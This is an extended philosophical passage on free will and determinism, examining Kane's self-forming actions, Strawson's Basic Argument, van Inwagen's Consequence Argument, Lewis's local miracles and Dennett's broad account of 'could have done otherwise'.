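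Dennett wrote that agent causation appeals primarily to "deeply religious philosophers" and that almost everyone else shuns it. That description doesn't fit at least one defender, William Rowe, who is best known for an argument against the existence of God. Robert Kane (2007), in the opening chapter of *Four Views on Free Will*, calls agent causation the most popular strategy among libertarians. Kane, also a libertarian, rejects it because he thinks it leaves the problem of chance unsolved and adds new mysteries.

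### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane asks readers to imagine the trial of a young man who beat a robbery victim to death. At first we are angry with him. As witnesses describe the neglect and sexual abuse he suffered as a child, some of our anger shifts to the people who mistreated him, but not all of it. We wonder whether those influences left anything for him to be responsible for. People who have never read philosophy ask this question, and it is the best reason to take the libertarian demand seriously.

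Kane holds that a person has *ultimate responsibility* for an act only if they are at least partly responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause of it or a sufficient motive for it. This condition allows some free acts to be determined. Dennett had argued that Martin Luther was taking responsibility when he broke with Rome and said "I can do no other." Kane agrees that Luther could be responsible even if his character left him no alternative that day, provided that his own earlier struggles had helped to form that character.

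The condition leads to a regress. Suppose the café thief's character made the theft inevitable. To be responsible, he must then have helped to form that character by earlier choices. If his earlier character made those choices inevitable, he must have helped to form that one too, and so on back to before he was born. Kane concludes that every responsible person has performed some acts that had no sufficient cause, which he calls *self-forming actions*.

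Chance alone does not make an action self-forming. For example, an assassin aims at a prime minister, but an undetermined twitch jerks his arm and he kills an aide instead. He could have done otherwise, but only by accident. Kane imagines a world in which God fixes everybody's purposes and leaves only slips like this to chance. People there could often have done something else, but they could never have wanted anything else, and Kane thinks they would lack free will. So in a self-forming action, the person's will must not already be set, and whichever option they take, they must act voluntarily, on purpose and for a reason.

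His main example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and call for help, but she is also ambitious and feels she can't miss the meeting. She has strong reasons for each choice and has not yet settled which matter more to her.

Kane supposes that two connected networks of neurons are active in her brain. One processes her moral reasons and the other her ambitious ones, and each disturbs the other. He suggests that this conflict causes chaos, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones. If so, the chaos might magnify quantum indeterminacy in single neurons until the state of her whole brain no longer determines which network will prevail. She has chosen when one of them reaches a certain threshold of activity.

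To show that the choice is hers, Kane compares it with solving a mathematical problem in a noisy room. The noise may make your success uncertain, but if you succeed, you are still the one who solved the problem. In another of his examples, a husband in a rage swings his arm down on his wife's favourite glass table, and chance events in his nerves leave it open whether the blow will be hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, chance doesn't excuse him. According to Kane, the businesswoman is making two efforts at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on, and each interferes with the other as the noise does. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she endorses as she decides.

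This theory is ingenious and needs no soul or special kind of causation. But the husband wanted only one thing, and chance could only help or hinder him, while the businesswoman wants two things, and which one she chooses depends on chance. Kane concedes that she does not control beforehand which choice will occur, but he says that she controls it when it occurs, by deciding.

Randolph Clarke called Kane's kind of ultimacy "wholly negative", as quoted in Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism*. He meant that Kane adds only the absence of a determining cause to the control a compatibilist would already grant the agent. Bob Doyle, who runs Information Philosopher, answers that the agent also controls which actions she considers. This may be true, but a compatibilist could say it too.

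### Effort or coin flip?

Dennett raised a similar objection with a thought experiment. Suppose that the indeterministic neurons the businesswoman needs for such choices die, and doctors replace them with a randomiser that does exactly what the neurons did. It contains radium, which is dangerously radioactive, so they keep it in a laboratory and send its output to her brain by radio. Most people would hesitate to call her choices free if they depended on radium in a laboratory, and Dennett couldn't see why the same randomness would make them any freer if it occurred inside her skull.

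Kane replied in correspondence that the source of indeterminacy must respond to what is happening in the agent's own will. John Lemos developed this reply in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will* (2017). He accepts the radio link, as long as the device responds to the agent's efforts and reasoning as a healthy brain would. Her choice would then be undetermined but not random, because her own effort would cause it whichever option she chose.

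Dennett (2017) objected in his *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* that her choice would be the product of her effort plus a quantum coin flip. If her will affects how the coin lands, he added, the result isn't undetermined.

That last step doesn't follow, because her reasons might fix the odds without fixing the result, as a weight inside a die does. A woman with a strong conscience might have a nine in ten chance of stopping to help, so her choice would respond to her will and still be undetermined. But this isn't enough for Lemos, because if the woman walks on, her character explains why that was unlikely, and nothing about her explains why it happened anyway. Her effort makes the act hers in the sense that she wanted it and did it for a reason, but a determined act can also be hers in that sense.

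Dennett compared the timing of chance in a life to the timing of a lottery draw. A lottery is just as fair if the organisers draw the winning ticket before they sell any. In a deterministic world, he suggested, all the "coin flips" of your life might as well be in your brain at birth, as long as nobody can read them in advance and use them against you. Kane would answer that the flips would then be sufficient causes of your actions that you weren't responsible for. Dennett's example shows that having the flips in your brain at birth would make no practical difference to you, but it can't show that only practical differences matter.

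Dennett also asked how anyone could apply Kane's theory in practice. Suppose that, of a hundred murderers, sixty had such bad upbringings or such damaged brains that we have good reason to excuse them, and ten are borderline cases. The other thirty have healthy brains and had normal or even exemplary upbringings. A compatibilist can hold the thirty responsible and argue about the ten. A follower of Kane has to know whether each of the thirty ever performed a self-forming action, but neither a biographer nor a neuroscientist could detect one.

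Lemos concedes that nobody can know this at present, but replies that compatibilism has the advantage only if it is true. He thinks it fails because people do not choose the characters they start with. Meanwhile, he recommends that we act as if people have libertarian free will, because the idea of desert matters so much to human dignity. His logical point is sound, since a condition can be necessary for responsibility even if nobody can check it. His advice is harder to accept, because courts that followed it would punish thirty people based on a theory about their neurons that its own defenders call unconfirmed.

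Mark Balaguer, another libertarian, thinks neuroscience must supply the missing evidence. Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, starts from "torn decisions", in which someone has reasons for several options, thinks none of them best and just picks. Everyone makes such decisions, whether about a job or a soft drink. If you pick Coke over root beer, your reasons may determine that you will choose, and that you will choose between those two. Balaguer's libertarianism requires only that in some such cases nothing else causally favors one option, so that the chances at the moment of choice are about as even as your reasons. He argues that there is not yet any good evidence for or against this. He has also argued that if this does happen, the decision is the person's own and not random. Dennett would deny this second claim, which no brain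 scan could settle.

### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson thinks that no discovery about the brain could help, because ultimate responsibility is impossible whether or not determinism is true. He calls his reasoning the *Basic Argument*, and his 1994 paper "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" gives several versions of it. One of them runs roughly as follows:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are, mentally speaking.
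2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for the way you are, at least in the respects that led to the act.
3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have made yourself that way, by choosing to, for reasons.
4. But you made that choice because of the way you were then, so you must have been truly responsible for being that way too.
5. The same applies to every earlier choice, and nobody can have completed an endless series of choices.
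6. So nobody is truly responsible for anything they do.

By "true" responsibility, Strawson means the kind that would make it at least make sense to suppose that heaven and hell could be just. The thief may have passed up a chance at twenty to become more honest. But he did so because of what he cared about then, and he cared about those things because of what he was like at fifteen.

Compatibilists cannot answer this argument by saying that a person responds to reasons, because how well he responds to them is part of the way he is. Libertarians face the same problem. When Kane's businesswoman first had to choose between conscience and ambition, probably as a child, she had made neither of them. If the way she was did not settle her choice, chance did, and she did not make the chance event either. An immaterial soul would not help, because people do not choose their souls. Sam Harris wrote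 that he can take no credit for not having the soul of a psychopath.

Kane answers by rejecting the first step for self-forming actions. On his view, the businesswoman makes herself a certain way by choosing, rather than choosing because of the way she already is, and she needs to be responsible for her character only to some degree. This stops the regress. But nothing in her explains why the act that stops it went one way and not the other, which is the difficulty that Dennett's coin flip brought out.

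### Responsibility without a first case

Dennett's own answer in *Freedom Evolves* was that the regress never needed stopping. He adapted an argument from the philosopher David Sanford that seems to prove mammals do not exist. Every mammal has a mammal mother, and only a finite number of mammals have ever lived. But if there has been even one mammal, it had a mammal mother, who had a mammal mother, and so on without end. So either there was a Prime Mammal, which had no mammal mother, or there have never been any mammals.

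Mammals obviously exist, so the argument must be mistaken. It wrongly assumes that they had a sharp beginning, and Dennett denied that meaning had one either. Maria Brincker (2015), in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*, quotes his advice that we should "quell our desire to draw lines". Dennett thought Kane's self-forming actions were like the Prime Mammal, a special first case that philosophers invent because they assume there has to be one.

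The comparison fits the way children grow up. Nobody blames a two-year-old for snatching a toy. Her parents ask her why she did it long before she can give a sensible answer, and by trying to answer she gradually learns to think about reasons. At six she can deserve a mild scolding, and at sixteen a serious one. She didn't become responsible on any particular day, and she didn't need to perform an undetermined act to get there.

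Dennett's reply refutes the argument that there can be no responsible acts now because there was no first one. It is less effective against Strawson. Mammalian traits such as fur, milk and a particular jaw built up over generations. Competence builds up in children in the same way, and if responsibility consists in competence, Dennett has explained where it comes from. But Strawson requires a responsible person to have made her own competence. A six-year-old helps to shape what she will be at seven, but she does it with abilities and inclinations that came from elsewhere. She makes many such small contributions as she grows up, but none of them from scratch.

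Dennett would not have minded this, because he thought that nobody has absolute responsibility and nobody needs it. In his reply to Lemos, he argued that no controller can control all of its own controls. If it therefore controlled nothing, there would be no control anywhere in the universe, yet engineers study control every day. He took this as a reductio ad absurdum of the libertarian demand. The argument does show that the thief can control himself without having created himself. Whether that much control can justify making him suffer is a question about desert, and Strawson had in mind desert great enough to justify heaven or hell.

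### Chance before the decision

In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett tried to help libertarians, starting with a defence of them that he found in David Wiggins. According to a familiar objection, every event is either determined or random, so an undetermined choice would be random, and nobody is responsible for what happens at random. Wiggins pointed out that "random" can mean "undetermined" or "pointless", and the objection works only if whatever is undetermined is also pointless. Dennett agreed, and looked for a place where chance could enter human action without making it pointless.

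Dennett started with an "answer box", an earlier version of the space pirate's gadget, in which chance also determines only which limb someone uses to answer easy questions. He called this a "cheap trick" because the chance is outside the person. He then moved it inside, with the example of a shopper who reaches for one of several hundred identical cans of tomato soup while a random event in her brain determines which one. Chance may settle the details of much of what we do in the same way. In the summer of 1974, people could predict that Richard Nixon would resign and that Gerald Ford would replace him, but they couldn't predict whether Nixon would mumble.

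These cases refute the view, held by philosophers such as A. J. Ayer, that free will requires determinism. They also count against Clark's claim that our reasoning would be unreliable if it weren't deterministic, because a brain can be reliable about what matters while chance affects the rest. But Dennett saw that a libertarian would want more, because a murderer whose decision to kill was determined is no freer if the angle of the blow was left to chance.

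The space pirate example, introduced in 2014, has the same limitation. In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris objected that Dennett had misread him, and that he had never said adding indeterminism alone would make responsibility impossible. If so, the two men hardly disagreed about chance, since both thought it could not make people free.

So Dennett moved the chance to before the decision. He took the idea from the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that invention takes two, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them. In Dennett's example, Jones, a graduate student, has a week to decide between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She accepts Swarthmore on the basis of six considerations, including salaries, students and colleagues. After she has phoned to accept, she thinks of a seventh, which would have made her choose Chicago if it had occurred to her in time.

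Chance may partly determine which considerations occur to someone in a given week. If so, nobody could have predicted Jones's decision for certain, even with complete knowledge of her beliefs and desires. Yet she made it by weighing reasons, and chance did not affect the weighing. In this *two-stage model*, a "consideration-generator", whose output is partly undetermined, first brings things to mind. The person's judgement then discards what is irrelevant and decides on the basis of the rest. In the café, chance might have affected whether the thief pictured the owner stranded without her bus fare, but his own judgement led him to dismiss the thought.

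The model has other attractions. It allows moral education to make a difference, by training people in what to notice and how to weigh it. It also explains why we take responsibility for decisions that turn out badly. Jones, for example, knew that she could have kept thinking, but she chose to stop. Dennett said that the model put indeterminism in the right place for libertarians, "if there is a right place at all", but he did not promise that it would satisfy them.

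Kane thought that the two-stage model left out the most important cases. Information Philosopher reports that in 1985 he called such models a "significant piece in the overall puzzle" but considered them suitable only for practical decisions. In these models, the person's judgement determines the result once the considerations have occurred to them, whereas Kane wanted chance in the moral decision itself. The businesswoman's case shows why, since she already knows about the victim and the meeting and only has to decide which to put first.

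Other libertarians think Dennett's proposal was better than Kane allowed. Doyle argues that if chance affects what comes to mind, nothing determined the choice before deliberation began, and that this is all the freedom from determinism anyone needs. In *Deliberating Deliberative Libertarian Views*, Logan Carter defends, against Kane's 2024 account, theories that put the indeterminism in deliberation. Carter argues that once we ask when in the process the indeterminism ends, we have no good reason to prefer Kane's account.

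Each placement has a drawback. If chance comes early, the decision makes sense given the person's reasons, but whether the man becomes a thief may depend on a thought that happened not to occur to him. If chance comes late, the person has both options fully in view, but nothing in him explains the choice between them. Dennett came to think that real chance was unnecessary in either place, because a brain could deliberate just as well using a process that only looks random, as computers do. He recalls that Doyle kept pressing him to find some role for genuine indeterminism, and that he eventually granted one. He would want determinism to be false if he ever had to play rock, paper, scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing god.

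### Mitchell's free agents

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, has revived the libertarian side with an argument from biology. His *Free Agents* (2023) tells an evolutionary story much like Dennett's, from single cells that move towards food to people who can think about their own motives. Dennett thought the story would be the same in a deterministic world, but Mitchell thinks that under determinism an animal's goals could make no difference to what it does, because the state of its particles would already fix every movement.

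Mitchell argues that physics at the level of particles leaves the future partly open, so the organisation of the whole animal can help to decide what happens. Nerve cells are noisy, and brains evolved to control this noise and sometimes to use it, for instance to come up with new options, which the animal then judges by its goals. Like Dennett, he credits evolution and learning with making brains respond to what signals mean, and his account does not involve a soul. He also rejects the demand for freedom from all prior causes, since a creature without a past would have no character and no reasons, and so there would be no one to be free.

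In *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), Henry Potter, George Ellis and Mitchell later argued that modern physics gives no good evidence for determinism, and that philosophers should stop treating it as the starting point. They also reject the idea of a deterministic world with a little randomness added. Brincker had already suggested something similar as a correction to Dennett. She accepts his gradualist account of freedom, but thinks it fits badly with his picture of a world made of tiny parts under fixed laws. She argues that because Dennett tells us not to draw sharp lines, he should not assume that there is a sharply defined bottom level.

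If Mitchell is right that physics is indeterministic, he can answer van Inwagen, whose argument assumes determinism, but he has not yet answered Strawson, whose argument works without that assumption. An animal that uses noise well does so because of how evolution and experience have organised it, and it did not choose that organisation. It is also not clear that indeterminism is necessary. By the interventionist test, an animal's goals can make a difference even if physical causes fix every movement. Unless Mitchell can show that this kind of difference is not enough, Dennett can accept nearly all of his biology without the indeterminism.

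### Is "levitation" a fair description?

The phrase "uncaused source of action" describes Chisholm's free agent fairly well, since he himself called a free agent an unmoved mover. He allowed that desires can incline people towards an act without making it inevitable, but he held that in the end nothing causes the choice except the person. Dennett found this last claim absurd.

The description is wrong about Kane, Balaguer and Mitchell. The businesswoman's upbringing gave her both her conscience and her ambition, and whichever she acts on will be one of the causes of what she does. Every step takes place in her neurons. Balaguer says that the best versions of libertarianism are materialistic, and that his own involves no dualism or irreducible agent causation. These philosophers deny only that the causes are *sufficient*. The decay of a radium atom is a physical event even though nothing determines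 when it will happen, and so is a difficult choice that the woman's brain leaves open until she makes it.

The remaining objection to theories like Kane's is that the indeterminism they require adds only chance, which gives a person no more control than she would have without it. This is a much better objection than the joke about levitation, since it treats Kane's indeterminism as useless rather than magical. Dennett seems to have known this, because he spends forty-two pages of *Freedom Evolves* on Kane's theory.

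## Could a determined person have done otherwise?

Even if chance gives nobody extra control, people may still lose something important if determinism is true. Those who blame the man in the café usually assume he could have handed the wallet in. In a deterministic world only one future was ever possible, and in that future he kept it. Van Inwagen concluded that nobody in such a world could ever have acted differently. If he was right and chance doesn't help either, his argument supports free will scepticism more than libertarianism.

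Followers of Harry Frankfurt deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Dennett agreed with them about some cases, such as Luther's, but he also wanted to keep the claim that the thief could have done otherwise. He thought the everyday version of this claim is compatible with determinism.

### The Consequence Argument

In *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), van Inwagen argued, in effect, that the thief could have handed in the wallet only if he could have made a law of nature false or changed the state of the world before his birth, and that he could do neither.

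The version that philosophers discuss most comes from van Inwagen's 1983 book, *An Essay on Free Will*. It uses an operator, N. "N *p*" means that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. For example, nobody has ever had a choice about whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Two rules govern the operator, with □ meaning "it is logically necessary that":

- **Rule alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
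- **Rule beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about *p*, or about the fact that *q* is true if *p* is, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

Beta sounds right when we apply it to ordinary misfortunes. If nobody had a choice about whether lightning struck the café, or about whether the café would burn down if struck, then nobody had a choice about whether it burned down.

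Now let *P₀* describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, let *L* state all the laws of nature, and let *P* be "The man keeps the wallet." Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out the argument in seven lines:

1. □((*P₀* & *L*) → *P*), which follows from determinism.
2. □(*P₀* → (*L* → *P*)), which is a rearrangement of line 1.
3. N(*P₀* → (*L* → *P*)), from line 2 by alpha.
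4. N*P₀*, a premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(*L* → *P*), from lines 3 and 4 by beta.
6. N*L*, a premise: nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. N*P*, from lines 5 and 6 by beta.

*P* could be any truth about what anybody does, so if the argument works, nobody in a deterministic world has a choice about anything. Hardly anyone objects to alpha, so an objection would most likely target beta or one of the two premises.

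### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that beta, as van Inwagen had stated it, is invalid. They first noticed that alpha and beta together imply a rule called *agglomeration*: if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about "*p* and *q*". The proof starts from the logical truth that if *p* is true, then if *q* is also true, "*p* and *q*" is true. By alpha, nobody has a choice about that logical truth. Applying beta twice then gives agglomeration.

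But agglomeration is false. Suppose you could toss a coin but leave it in your pocket. The coin does not fall heads, and you have no choice about that, because you can toss a coin but you can't make it fall heads. It does not fall tails either, and you have no choice about that for the same reason. Yet you do have a choice about whether it does neither, because if you had tossed it, it would have fallen one way or the other. Since alpha looks safe, beta must be the faulty rule.

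Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of his operator. He now called a truth *untouchable* if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. The coin is not a counterexample under this definition. If you had tossed it, it might have fallen heads, so "The coin does not fall heads" was never untouchable.

After being wrong about the first version, van Inwagen was much less confident of the second, but Hausmann thinks his doubt was unnecessary. Hausmann notes that a truth is untouchable if and only if it would still have been true no matter which of the actions they were able to take people had taken. If *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" both pass this test, both would still have been true whichever of those actions people had taken, so *q* would have been true as well. Hausmann derives the revised rule from the standard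 logic of statements about what would have happened.

The new definition has some strange results. A barber who shaves himself counts as "able to falsify" every falsehood, including "2 + 2 = 5", because he is able to do something (shave) and 2 + 2 is not 5 when he does it. This doesn't affect the argument, which concerns only truths. But it shows that the premises now contain a technical notion, so we can't rely on how obvious they sounded when they were about having a choice. With the revised operator, line 6 means that nobody was ever able to do anything such that, had they done it, a law of nature might have been false. That is much less obvious than the claim that nobody can break the laws of physics.

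### Breaking a law and acting so that a law would have been broken

If the thief had handed the wallet in, either the past or the laws of nature would have had to be different, because the actual past and the actual laws together lead to the theft. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) distinguishes two compatibilist replies. "Multiple-pasts" compatibilists say that the laws would have been the same but the past would have been different. They mean that a different past would have led up to the different act, not that the thief can change the past. "Local-miracle" compatibilists say that one of the actual laws would have been false.

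David Lewis gave the second reply in his 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" In his view, if the thief had handed the wallet in, the world would have been just as it actually was until shortly before he did so. Then a small event would have occurred that the actual laws forbid. Perhaps a few extra neurons would have fired. Lewis called this a "divergence miracle", and he distinguished two claims about the thief's abilities:

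- **The strong claim:** the thief was able to break a law. He could have done something that would itself have been a law-breaking event, or would have caused one.
- **The weak claim:** the thief was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken.

Lewis rejected the strong claim and accepted the weak one. Someone who could run faster than light could break a law of nature, because the running itself would violate it, but handing in a wallet would not itself violate any such law. The extra neurons would have fired before the thief acted, and his act would not have caused them to fire.

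The distinction is a problem for van Inwagen whichever way he reads N. If N concerns the weak ability, as it does after his repair, beta is valid, but Lewis can deny line 6. If N concerns the strong ability, line 6 is true, but beta fails at the last step, because the thief could have made "The man keeps the wallet" false by handing it in, even though he could not have caused a law to be false.

Many philosophers think this reply requires giving up too much. *No Easy Compatibilism* calls it counterintuitive, because people ordinarily take the laws to limit what they can do, and notes that Lewis must also partly give up the idea that the past is fixed, since the miracle comes before the act. Van Inwagen answered that acting freely in a deterministic world would require the ability to perform miracles. Lewis thought that laws are only the regularities in the best summary of everything that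 ever happens. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) defends him against van Inwagen's charge but argues that, given this view of laws, he cannot rule out that we are able to perform miracles. She thinks he needs a broadly conditional account of ability, which incompatibilists tend to reject.

Lewis was working on an account of ability before he died in 2001. According to *Nihil Obstat*, by Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, he left an outline in which a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it. An obstacle is something that *robustly* prevents the action. A locked door between the thief and the café's staff would presumably be an obstacle, and a compatibilist has to explain why the state of the world in 1900 is not one.

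Lewis's reply is best understood as a defence. It shows that someone who accepts the weak claim can believe in both determinism and the thief's alternatives without contradiction, but it gives no reason to think that the thief had any.

### Is everything inevitable in a deterministic world?

Dennett tried to supply such a reason in *Freedom Evolves*. He thought people fear determinism partly because they think it makes everything inevitable, and he used Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells from *Real Patterns*, to argue that it doesn't. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off.

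A row of three "on" cells in an empty grid shows how the rule works. The middle cell has two "on" neighbours, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one touch all three, so they come on. The row becomes a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

A *glider* consists of five cells and moves diagonally, regaining its shape every four ticks. When it hits an *eater*, a bridge of cells forms between them. The bridge then dies of overcrowding, which removes part of both patterns. The eater repairs itself but the glider can't, and after four ticks the glider is gone.

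Enthusiasts design large structures out of such parts. They can't do it by trial and error, because a grid a million cells wide and a million high has two to the trillionth power possible starting positions. They think about gliders and eaters instead, and about how to keep stray debris from wrecking what they have built. Some structures swallow or deflect whatever comes at them, and others repair the damage. Dennett thought it natural to say that such structures avoid harm. He also pointed out that "inevitable" originally means "unavoidable", and he argued as follows:

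1. In some deterministic worlds, there are avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So there are some things that the avoiders in those worlds avoid.
3. Whatever something avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Conrad, a critic Dennett invented, objects to the first premise. He says real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen, and given the starting position, the glider was never going to wreck the structure. Dennett replies, as he does about ducking a baseball, that you can avoid something even if it was never really going to happen.

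Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, grants the first premise for the sake of argument but objects to Dennett's inference from it. Suppose an eater destroys a glider before it can hit a delicate structure. The structure has avoided a collision, so the collision was not inevitable. Incompatibilists never claimed otherwise, because their claim is that everything that *happens* in a deterministic world is inevitable, and the collision did not happen. The eater's destruction of the glider did happen, and Dennett's argument doesn't show that anything could have prevented it.

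The café example has the same gap. If the thief steps back to avoid a falling tray, it follows that the tray's hitting him was avoidable, but not that his stepping back was, still less that his keeping the wallet was.

Steward offers two further premises that would fill the gap in Dennett's argument: whatever is avoidable *could have* happened, and if something else could have happened, not everything that did happen was inevitable. An incompatibilist will deny that anything else could have happened in the Game of Life. So the argument about avoiders cannot settle the matter without an account of "could have".

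### Austin's missed putt

Compatibilists had long had such an account. In 1912 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "He could have done otherwise" may mean that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Determinism is compatible with that, since the thief would have handed the wallet in if he had chosen to. Gary Watson (1982) points out in his introduction to the anthology *Free Will* that anyone who reads "can" this way will reject a principle behind van Inwagen's argument, that if you can make a statement false, you can make false anything that entails it. The thief would have made "The man keeps the wallet" false if he had chosen to, but no choice of his would have altered the distant past.

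But someone may be unable to make a particular choice. An addict might have refused a drug if she had chosen to, even though her addiction made that choice impossible. Most people would say that she could not have refused.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought that such "ifs" were a mistake. In a famous footnote he imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if conditions had been different or if he had tried, since he did try. He added that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have done it that time.

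Dennett focused on the last remark. If Austin meant *precisely* the same conditions, no experiment could confirm his belief. If he lined up ten similar putts on the same green and sank nine, nearly everyone would agree that he could have holed the one he missed. But with each putt the sun would be a little lower, the grass a little drier, and Austin a little more tired or more relaxed. Dennett argued that these differences make the experiment informative, because having an ability means succeeding across a range of slightly different conditions.

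If we instead rewound a deterministic world to the moment before the putt and let it run again, Austin would miss every time, and we would learn nothing about his golf. A beginner who sank one putt by a fluke would sink it in every replay and look infallible. Cars have abilities in the same sense. Dennett imagined driving at 60 miles an hour and truthfully saying that the car can also do 80. It can't do 80 with the accelerator exactly where it is, but nobody infers that it can only do 60.

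Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, made the idea more exact by using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete description of one way that things might go. In their simplified version, it is a function that assigns a 1 or a 0 to every point in space at every time, depending on whether there is matter there. They treated "Austin could have holed the putt" as a claim about some set of worlds, *X*:

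◇ₓ ∃*x* (*x* is Austin & *x* holes the putt)

This means that in at least one world in *X*, somebody enough like Austin to count as him holes the putt. Whether this is true depends on which worlds *X* contains. On the *narrow method*, *X* contains only worlds that have the same laws as the actual world and exactly match it at the moment before the putt. If determinism is true, the actual world is the only such world, and Austin misses. On the *broad method*, *X* also contains worlds that differ from ours in small ways, and he holes the putt in some of them.

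*X* can also be too broad. Suppose Austin was a hopeless golfer. There are possible worlds in which he takes lessons for years and becomes a champion, but they don't show that he could have holed that putt. Taylor and Dennett admitted that logic alone cannot determine exactly how broad *X* should be. They thought this vagueness was already in our everyday judgements about what could have happened.

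### The program that could have castled

Taylor and Dennett also applied their method to a machine that everyone agrees is deterministic. Two chess programs play each other repeatedly on one computer, using "random" numbers from a fixed formula at some choice points. The games differ from one another, but exactly the same series would follow if you switched the computer off and started the same program again, as Taylor and Dennett observed in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*.

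Suppose that neither program castles in one of these games, although the rules allowed both to. A programmer investigates and finds that program A evaluated castling and rated it almost as highly as the move it made. If she changes one digit in the random numbers, or moves one unimportant pawn, A castles. Program B rates castling so low that no small change would make it castle. By the broad method, A could have castled but B could not. By the narrow method, neither could have, so the programmer loses the difference she needs to know about to improve B.

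Information Philosopher objects that the games would not come out the same each time with a source of real quantum randomness. That is true, but it doesn't affect the comparison, because A would castle in some of the reruns and B still never would.

The thief's case works the same way. If he would have handed in the wallet had he noticed a photograph of the owner's children, or had he been paid the day before, then by the broad method he could have handed it in. A kleptomaniac who would have kept it in both cases, and even with a policeman at the next table, could not have handed it in. This is close to how people judge such cases, and they can do it without knowing any physics.

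Taylor and Dennett thought that incompatibilists also confuse two relations that we call causing. Betty's tripping Arthur is *sufficient* for his fall if he falls in every similar world in which she trips him, and *necessary* if he stays on his feet in every similar world in which she doesn't. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world in 1900 was sufficient for the theft. It doesn't follow that this exact state was necessary, since the same theft might have happened in a world where one distant atom was somewhere else. This helps to explain why we don't name the state of the world in 1900 when someone asks what caused the theft. It doesn't affect van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, which requires only sufficiency.

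### The very same conditions

Incompatibilists can accept nearly everything Dennett said about golf and chess. They reply that he was describing a *general* ability, which a person can have without being able to use it on a particular occasion. A pianist in a prison cell still knows how to play the piano, but she could not have played last night, because there was no piano. On this view, if determinism is true, we are all in the pianist's position with respect to everything we don't do. Austin still had his skill when he missed the putt, but given the exact state of the world, he could not have holed it.

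Dennett's method distinguishes the pianist from Austin. Small changes in circumstances would have put Austin's ball in the hole, but they would not have put a piano in the pianist's cell last night. So Dennett could say that Austin had something on the occasion that the pianist lacked. The incompatibilist will ask why it matters what would have happened after small changes that never occurred.

Steward uses this point against the argument about inevitability. If "could have" has a broad and a narrow sense, so does "inevitable", since to call something inevitable is roughly to say that nothing else could have happened. Dennett can then show that determinism does not make everything inevitable in the broad sense, but it plainly does in the narrow sense, because he defined determinism as the thesis that only one future is physically possible. Dennett suggested that the narrow sense is empty,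 since the universe is not an agent trying to avoid anything. Steward replies that a word's use need not stay tied to its origin. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", and we still use it of events that have nothing to do with anyone's abilities. She adds that somebody who worries about freedom wants to know what he could have done in the actual situation, and will not be reassured by hearing about slightly different ones.

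In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett wrote that no serious investigator of possibilities uses the narrow method, and that those who think it reveals "real" possibility should explain why anyone should care about it. John Martin Fischer (2003) offered an explanation in his review of the book. He argued that when we think about what to do, we picture several paths leading from where we are now, each continuing the same actual past under the actual laws. A benefit on one of these paths gives us a reason to act only if we can "get there from here".

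Fischer's picture is natural, and it explains why the narrow sense has worried people for so long. But nobody can use the narrow method to make a decision. To find out which single path is open, the thief would need to know the exact state of his brain and of everything that could affect it, and the outcome depends partly on deliberation he hasn't finished. He can use knowledge of what would happen if he did one thing or the other. Fischer grants that our ignorance makes broad notions of possibility appropriate in much of science, but he argues that they may still leave out something that matters to freedom. The usefulness of the broad notion doesn't prove him wrong. Fischer thinks that moral responsibility does not require the narrow kind of alternative, so he and Dennett disagree mainly about whether its absence is a loss.

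Everyday excuses might show which sense of "could have done otherwise" matters for blame. Watson imagines belonging to a nudist club and being criticized for staying dressed at dinner. Pleading determinism would be a joke, because his clothes are not glued on, nobody is stopping him, and he knows how to undress. An incompatibilist may answer that the plea is laughable only because nobody can produce the deterministic explanation. If somebody did, and it was that he had a phobia about exposing himself, we would doubt that he could have undressed. Determinism, the incompatibilist argues, would mean that everything anyone does has an explanation like that.

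Watson doubts that our response to phobias supports this. Phobias may not be examples of strict determinism, and even if they are, that may not be why we excuse people who have them. The broad method better explains why we excuse them. Someone with a severe phobia would have stayed dressed across a wide range of circumstances, however good his reasons for undressing, while someone who merely felt like keeping his shirt on would not.

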